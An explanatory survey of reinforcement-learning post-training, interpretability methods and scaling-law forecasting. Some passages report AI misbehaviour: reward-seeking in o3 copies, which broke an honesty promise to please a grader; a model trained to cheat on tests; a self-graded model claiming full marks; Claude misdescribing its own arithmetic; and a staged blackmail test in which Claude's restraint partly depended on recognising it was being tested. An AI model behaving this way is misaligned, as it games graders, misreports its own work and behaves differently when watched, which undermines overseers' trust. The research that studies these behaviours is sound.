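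In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on artificial chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. The researchers knew exactly what pretraining contained and could check every rewrite the model made, whereas with an ordinary language model nobody can be sure that a solution wasn't in the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve held-out problems, and the researchers describe this as the emergence of new reasoning strategies. Symbol rewriting is very different from mathematics or programming, so the study is better evidence about what reinforcement learning can do than about how much of a commercial model's ability comes from it.

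As reasoning models have become more capable, their written reasoning has increasingly included odd, apparently nonsensical language. In Koller's experiments, reported in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), this happened specifically when the training task required behaviour that could not be drawn out of the base model, so it may be a visible side effect of going beyond amplification. Unlike training on written examples, a reward for the final answer does not keep the wording normal, because the reward is the same whatever words lead to that answer. Koller also proved that limiting this drift limits the expected reward. The evidence depends on how hard one tries to draw a behaviour out of the base model, and pass@k has the same problem.

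Another set of experiments from 2025 suggests that the reward does not explain every gain. Researchers trained models on mathematics using rewards with little or no connection to correctness, including random ones. Some of these rewards gave Alibaba's Qwen models gains comparable to the 29.1% gain from rewarding correct answers, but OLMo and Llama models, from other developers, barely improved.

Under the simple rule, random rewards give no behaviour an average advantage, so the rate of each behaviour should rise and fall without a trend. Selection for correct answers therefore cannot explain the Qwen gains. The researchers thought that training might be exposing abilities learned in pretraining, but said they did not fully understand how. A developer who sees a score rise after reinforcement learning cannot assume that the model learned from the reward. Checking would require a comparison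 run with random rewards, preferably on more than one family of models.

Reinforcement learning selects among behaviours by varying the attempts at each step while the weights stay the same. Evolution strategies instead vary the weights and score each altered copy, as did Gan and Isola's experiments with random changes to pretrained models. This could in principle find behaviours that are too rare for reinforcement learning to sample. If a random change turned a one-in-a-million behaviour into a one-in-ten behaviour, a few attempts by that copy would reveal it. Gan and Isola's results don't establish that this happens, since part of the gain came from better formatting.

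### Traits that spread from one task to another

Selection on one task can also change what a model does on others. Some of Beam's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. Reflection's researchers then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and they had to add two graders that penalised this and similar habits.

The simple rule leaves this out, but a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, has a place for it. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which discusses the links between evolutionary equations and learning, gives it in this form:

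change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E[w × Δz] ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how strongly each individual is represented in the next round, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures transmission, which is any change in the trait between an individual and its successors.

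In the example of a model that checks its work, z is 1 for attempts that include checking and 0 for the rest. The checking attempts have a w of 1.65 and the others have a w of 1, so w̄ is 1.065. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.0585, and dividing it by w̄ gives 0.055. The transmission term is zero, so the rate of checking rises from 10% to 15.5%, as before.

In a real network the same weights produce every behaviour, so rewarding one attempt also changes how the model acts elsewhere. In the Price equation, Beam's unnecessary questions would count as transmission. The equation can divide a past change into selection and transmission, but a forecast also needs a theory of how strongly each trait will be selected and what will carry over.

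Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Apollo, an AI safety laboratory, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the team checked it on different reinforcement-learning set-ups.

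One such pressure may be the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it works out what the grader rewards and does that. The simple rule shows why variety could matter. Suppose training lasts 20 steps, and any strategy that works earns 0.5 more reward. A narrow trick starts out in 10% of attempts and works in only one environment, while a general strategy starts out in 0.01% and works in all of them. If training uses only the environment where the trick works, it multiplies both by e^10 relative to strategies that fail, so the trick remains a thousand times as common as the general strategy.

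Now divide the same 20 steps among ten environments, each with its own trick. Each trick gets only two steps and grows by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy benefits from all 20 and grows by a factor of about 22,000, which makes it about eight times as common as the trick in any given environment. (This assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between environments, and it ignores the difficulty of sampling something that starts at 0.01%.)

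*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis with a more careful toy model, in which more varied training could make up for a lower starting rate of reasoning about reward. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where such reasoning won and those where it lost was roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate required multiplying the variety by about the same factor. Developers generally want varied training because it should produce broadly useful skills. If these models are right, that variety also favours attention to the grader.

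### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A rising score can mean that a model is doing more tasks as intended or that it is getting better at producing whatever the grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart.

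Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of made-up documents about what graders and other authorities prefer. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks. If their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the researchers counted the difference as reward-seeking.

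To measure reward-seeking, the researchers used documents in which the grader and another authority had opposing preferences. OpenAI explains in its post on the study that a model that read many documents about one coding style might use that style simply because it had seen it so often. With opposing preferences, both styles appear in the documents, and only who prefers which changes.

The researchers applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised to be honest and then could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. An early copy broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage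 points to 78.

Across 14 programming tests, the grader's supposed coding preferences also tended to influence the model more as training went on, although the trend varied from test to test. The effect changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the influence did not grow just because later versions of the model responded more to documents of any kind.

The team also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. This gives some support to the method, since a model trained to chase reward should score high on a measure of reward-seeking.

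The o3 copies all came from a single run, so the experiment can't show how much the trend would vary between repeats. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, whose developers had published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the models and their training differed in many ways. The selection models allow either outcome, depending on how common reasoning about the grader was at the start and how varied the training was. Nobody has yet measured these two quantities in both o3 and Olmo 3 and checked whether they explain the difference.

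### Sixty runs from the same start

Chance affects which behaviours appear in the attempts used for reinforcement learning. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will not include it about 19% of the time. If it occurs in 1%, this rises to 85%. Common behaviours spread faster than rare ones, so small chance differences early in training can have effects later.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tested an extreme case in which a model graded itself. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving criteria, and used that number as the reward. The experiment had 60 runs of 600 steps each. In half of them, Zhong also told the model, when asking for the number, that it was in training and could use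 the chance to shape itself.

All the runs started from the same weights and used the same questions in the same order, yet no two ended up quite alike. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, one group of answers read like those of a Party loyalist, and other answers were strings of hyphenated words. One model learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, but the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

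Zhong calls this a toy project, and some of the stranger claims should be discounted. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, so their "yes" to a question about consciousness meant little.

The set-up in Zhong's runs also made divergence unusually likely. The model graded its own answers, so each change to the model could also change how it graded the next ones, and an accidental preference could reinforce itself. An outside grader scores the same answer in the same way throughout training, which pulls different runs towards the same kinds of answer. Checkable tasks leave much less room for accidental preferences to reinforce themselves, because a program that tests code gives the same code the same result in every run, however the model has changed.

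## What looking inside trained networks has explained

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks produce their results. They may want to explain a capability that a finished model has, detect one while it forms during training, or predict one before training starts. Nearly all their success so far has been with finished models.

### How researchers trace a computation

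A neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A sets them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts and has the same value for B and C. But multiplying each neuron's value by the corresponding number in A's pattern and adding the results gives 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. Knowing the patterns is therefore enough to tell the concepts apart, at least when only one is active.

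Researchers call these patterns features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, also tried on a smaller model with 18 layers, has four steps:

1. Train a second network to imitate the original model's neurons using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this replacement had 30 million features.
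2. Label the features by looking at the texts in which each is active.
3. For one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output. Drop the weak links and group related features. The result is called an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph implies.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step account is correct but incomplete.

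The fourth step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues intervene in a way that guarantees some internal effects will match the graph, so they give the most weight to changes in Claude's output.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in training to add without carrying digits, using two paths at once. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

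When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had used a different method, so a developer who relied on this account would have been wrong about how it adds. Claude had learned to add separately from learning to explain addition as people do.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The answer is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that they had identified a general mechanism for addition, although they don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for a sum.

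A larger gap in the method is that it takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model retrieved information from one place and not another. Baherwani and colleagues' transplant experiments suggest that finding the right attention patterns is often the hard part of learning a new skill.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure also counts prompts that the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of Claude's capabilities. (When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within an hour or two, not counting the checks.)

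The researchers expected Claude to improvise its rhymes when it reached the end of a line. But in about half the poems they examined, features for possible rhyming words were active before the line began. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. So people who knew the model well had guessed wrong about the mechanism behind an ability it already had. They expect such mechanisms to become harder to guess as models become more capable.

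### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a network to be less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

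Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the network was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string.

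A circuit for closing Python lists showed what a good explanation can add to ordinary testing. A flat list ends with one bracket and a nested list with two. The model told them apart by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checking whether the average was high enough. Here is how that would work with a made-up threshold of 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model adds |
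|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correctly |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correctly |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrongly |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two, wrongly |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists and stray brackets would cause errors, and both did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Someone who tested only short lists without stray brackets would have concluded that the model could count brackets. The circuit therefore let the researchers predict where a capability would fail, but only in a model that had already been trained.

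A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time interpreting each of three circuits, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple. They have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. They add that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

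Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models. The interpretability company Goodfire works without sparse training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), it splits a trained language model's weights into simple components that add up exactly to the original weights. It tests the result by searching for combinations of supposedly irrelevant components that change the model's behaviour.

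### The strongest results of 2026

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains much larger models, but in less detail. It describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude uses when it reasons without writing anything down. Anthropic calls this set the J-space.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers used backpropagation to measure how a small change in a language model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing a given word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to remove effects peculiar to any one prompt. This left, for each word, a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to use that word. The patterns most strongly present at any moment give a readable list of words.

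To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal first. The word "spider" was in the J-space partway through the computation, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so at least four computations used the same representation.

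*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Hugging Face, points out that many people have already claimed to read a language model's mind. A list of plausible words would be weak evidence, since researchers can easily read too much into it. The swaps are much stronger evidence because the answers changed as the explanation predicted.

The researchers also removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions and finding facts in passages. But its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model. This result explains more than a circuit for one prompt does, because it shows that a group of capabilities depends on a shared mechanism.

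However, the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so this explanation does not cover most of what Claude does. The technique finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Anthropic discovered the J-space, which nobody had designed, in models it had already trained.

AI systems may soon do much of the slow work of interpretation. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tested AI agents on repairing 42 deliberately damaged neural networks, with 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network allowed for each repair. A case counted as solved if the agent recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80.0% on average and solved 72.6% of cases, while the next-best model, GPT-6.2 Sol, solved 34.5%. Astra did best on image classifiers, where it recovered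 96.5% on average, compared with 80.7% on language networks. Finding and undoing damage takes some understanding of a network, but an agent can do it without being able to explain how the undamaged network worked.

### How much understanding is enough?

Dario Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability was urgent. The essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as calling developers' lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He was also optimistic, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. That goal requires methods that rarely miss anything important, though not a full explanation of every capability. The attribution graphs of 2025 were far from that reliable. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model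 was safe.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, still wants a full account of how models compute. According to Barez and colleagues, people who share this aim argue that a partial explanation can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexplained part. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular-addition circuit, now favours more limited aims. He and his co-authors argue that researchers should choose problems whose solution would help make future models safe, and use whatever methods work, even those that don't involve looking inside the model.

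A partial account of a network can be enough to answer a question about its behaviour. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but never did. Its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" early on. When Anthropic's researchers switched off patterns of this kind, the model threatened blackmail some of the time, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test. But the experiment doesn't explain how Claude composes a persuasive threat, so it adds little to our understanding of that capability.

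A third group, which includes Stella Biderman, wants to understand models through the data, objectives and scale that produce them. One of their methods is to follow mechanisms inside models through training, but some of the best evidence for their view comes from studies of training data that did not look inside the models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models' success at numerical reasoning depended strongly on how often the relevant terms appeared in the pretraining data. In a more recent experiment, O'Brien and others removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and adding it through further training was difficult.

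Developers can sometimes ensure that a model will lack certain knowledge without understanding any of its circuits. It's harder to ensure that a model will have a skill. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on the same data with the same settings, and only some learned to add longer numbers. Knowing the data also wouldn't have revealed that Claude adds along two paths, or that a stray bracket would confuse a sparse model. Understanding data, objectives and scale is enough to make some decisions about training, but not to explain what a network learned.

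### Detecting and predicting capabilities

Induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, provide the best example of a capability that researchers have followed as it formed. Olsson and others (2022) looked for their appearance by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference measures how much the model benefits from more context.

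In the models they studied, this benefit grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed, though the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. To test whether the heads were responsible, the researchers changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to use context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier, which is much better evidence than timing alone.

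In another study, a language model trained to fill in missing words developed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure before its scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. To use such a pattern as a warning of a coming capability gain, developers would have to know which one to watch for.

One possible way around this is to track a general property of the network instead of a known mechanism. The local learning coefficient measures, roughly, how complex a solution is, based on how much of the space around the current weights has a similarly low loss. Wang and others tracked it for each attention head in a two-layer transformer and found a previously undescribed circuit for common token sequences, without specifying in advance what kind of head they were looking for. But the coefficient takes a lot of computation to estimate. Barez and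 colleagues report that researchers have tried the head-by-head version only on toy models, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a sudden change before it happened.

Inspecting a network's internals has come closest to forecasting in studies of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In one 2026 study, internal activity measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards. In another, when fine-tuning had made a model broadly misaligned, internal features sometimes revealed this before behavioural tests did. Both studies concern how a model is inclined to behave, not whether it can do something new.

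Before pretraining, a model's weights are random, so there is nothing learned to inspect. Inspection could still help with forecasting if researchers found the beginnings of a mechanism in small models and learned how it develops with scale, but no one appears to have predicted a new capability in a frontier model this way. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of forecasting as underdeveloped. For now, developers have to forecast what a large model will do mainly from how smaller models perform.

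## Predicting a large model from small ones

Before an expensive pretraining run, developers usually train a series of much smaller models in the same way. They look for a pattern in the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. Researchers call a formula fitted to such results a scaling law, although it only summarises past measurements. Forecasting a task score usually takes two fits. The first predicts the loss from a model's size and data, and the second predicts the score from the loss.

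### Fitting the loss

The most widely used formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers know N, D and L for each small model, and use a computer to find the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) that best match the measured losses.

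Suppose the fit gives E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,200 and exponents of 1/3. (I have made these up to keep the arithmetic easy.)

A model with 1 billion weights has a size term of 400/1,000 = 0.4. With 27 billion tokens, its data term is 1,200/3,000 = 0.4, so its loss is 2.5. With eight times as many weights and tokens, both terms halve and the loss is 2.1.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the larger model needs 64 times as much compute. If developers always divide compute optimally between weights and data, the avoidable loss, L − E, is proportional to compute^(−ab/(a+b)). The exponent here is −1/6, and 64^(1/6) is 2, so the formula again gives half the avoidable loss.

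E is the hardest constant to estimate, because small models are far from reaching it. Suppose two small models have losses of 3.3 and 2.5, and the second has eight times the weights and data of the first. A curve with E = 1.7 and a slightly steeper one with E = 1.8 can both pass through these two points. For a third model with eight times the weights and data of the second, the curves predict losses of 2.10 and 2.13. For a model with 1,000 times the weights and data of the second, they predict 1.78 and 1.86.

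Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they fitted the formula to several independent samples of 128 runs, using models with 4 to 34 million weights. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely, and a forecast far enough beyond the data depends almost entirely on E.

The fit also depends on how well researchers have trained the small models. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size, and used the best results at each size to forecast the loss of models with up to 268 million weights. They couldn't see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. They got a rough one with 64 and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

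Small models need this much tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. A miss makes the small model look worse than its design allows, which distorts the curve. This much tuning is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

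### From loss to score

Task scores have a floor and a ceiling, so researchers often use an S-shaped curve to convert loss into a score. One such curve is:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(20(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which a model scores 50, and the number 20 sets how steep the curve is. Researchers estimate both from the small models. The table shows how a small error in the predicted loss changes the forecast.

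| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Actual score if the loss is 0.02 higher | Actual score if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ + 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| L₀ + 0.1 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| L₀ | 50 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| L₀ − 0.1 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 91.7 |

An error of 0.02 is less than 1% of a loss of 2.1, but at the midpoint it shifts the forecast by about 10 points. The variation of about 0.003 between repeated runs would shift it by only 1.5 points. After one eightfold increase, the forecasts from the two curves with different values of E would differ by about 13 points if the first curve put the model at the midpoint. So most of the risk of a wrong forecast comes from extending the curve, at least for skills that do not split runs into two groups.

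The conversion curve can be wrong too, especially if all the small models are near the bottom of it. A model with a loss of L₀ + 0.2 should get about 9 of 500 questions right. If it happens to get only 6 right, a fit through that point will put L₀ about 0.02 too low, even if the steepness is known exactly. This three-question difference will make the forecast for a model at the true midpoint 10 percentage points too low.

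### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It used a simpler formula with compute as the only input, fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and the forecast closely matched the final loss.

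OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It didn't extrapolate the ordinary score. For each problem, it took the logarithm of the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, and then averaged over the problems:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. The average pass rate is 25.5%, and the formula's left-hand side is 2.65. If the harder problem's pass rate rises to 10%, the average pass rate reaches only 30%, but the left-hand side drops to 1.50. The logarithm therefore shows progress on hard problems long before the average pass rate changes much.

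However, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this method can't use a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

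These forecasts are strong evidence that some gains are predictable across a very large range of compute. But they predict average performance on groups of problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale. They also left out the 15 problems on which success would most clearly have been a new capability.

The GPT-4 Technical Report includes one task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

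### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice score is often no easier to forecast than a programming score, even though the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

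A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation, including many that aren't among the options in a multiple-choice question. The evaluator rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the highest probability, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly when one of them gets the remaining 0.6. A larger model can also give the correct option a higher probability than a smaller model does, yet get wrong a question the smaller one got right. This happens if the probability of the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.04 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.005 to 0.05.

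Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed pretraining compute. The log-probability of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities among the answer options reduced that share to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

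Using the Brier score did not restore the lost relationship. In 2023, Schaeffer and other colleagues had used this score to make some sudden jumps disappear, but a smoother score is not necessarily more predictable. The Brier score still depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the effects may not cancel out. A good forecast might need a separate curve for every option of every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which helps such a method, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

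### How many tasks follow a regular curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as the pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

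The apparent trend could also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, they have to measure the losses on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed.

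They also compared two studies that used some of the same tasks and training data. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. So some of the irregularity comes from how researchers design their experiments, and the 39% figure doesn't measure the share of all capabilities that are predictable.

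Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights in 130 experiments at Apple and skipped the loss altogether. For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, they fitted each task score directly to compute:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

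The formula is Q = exp(−A·C^(−α)), where Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is compute, and A and α are constants for the task. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. If a model has an accuracy of 10% and α is 0.2, multiplying the compute by 10 raises accuracy to 23%. Further tenfold increases raise it to 40% and then 56%. With a tenth of the original compute, accuracy would be only 2.6%, so this formula also produces an S-shaped curve.

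The researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their formula, which predicts the score directly, with the usual method of predicting a loss and then converting it into a score. Their formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the usual method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The loss was closely related to the score among models they had already trained. They attribute the larger errors to having to predict the loss first, since converting it into a score can magnify any mistake, as in the example with a loss error of 0.02.

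Lourie and colleagues are more pessimistic than Krajewski and colleagues, but their results are compatible. Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks as they found them and measured how often one kind of curve appeared. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks, kept the training method and data fixed, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained on a different collection of web text, the models stayed near chance on code and maths, so they had no curve to fit for those tasks. Their method works well under the conditions they set, but it would not work for a task on which scores change direction with scale.

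A more flexible method might work on some irregular tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's performance from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. However, any regularities it uses are hidden in its weights.

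### Tests that need a full solution

Many of the abilities people care about involve writing a solution instead of picking one. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts for 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried to predict the result of the Pythia model trained with the most compute from the results of those trained with less.

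On GSM8K, forecasts based on compute became reliable only when the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, that model needed about a thirtieth. Forecasts from much smaller models had larger errors and unstable constants. OpenAI had successfully forecast HumanEval performance across a 1,000-fold gap in compute, but it had left out the hardest problems and used models whose abilities on the rest it could measure.

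The fits also imply an implausible ceiling. For single attempts at GSM8K, the loss-like quantity −log(pass rate) levelled off at about 2, which would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, although its training data included some of the benchmark's practice problems. The ceiling therefore applies at most to the Pythia models and their data.

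Schaeffer and colleagues found a steadier relationship between the pass rate and the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The fitted constants barely changed even when the models used to estimate them had 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the resulting forecasts were only about as accurate as the other forecasts. A developer would also have to predict that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

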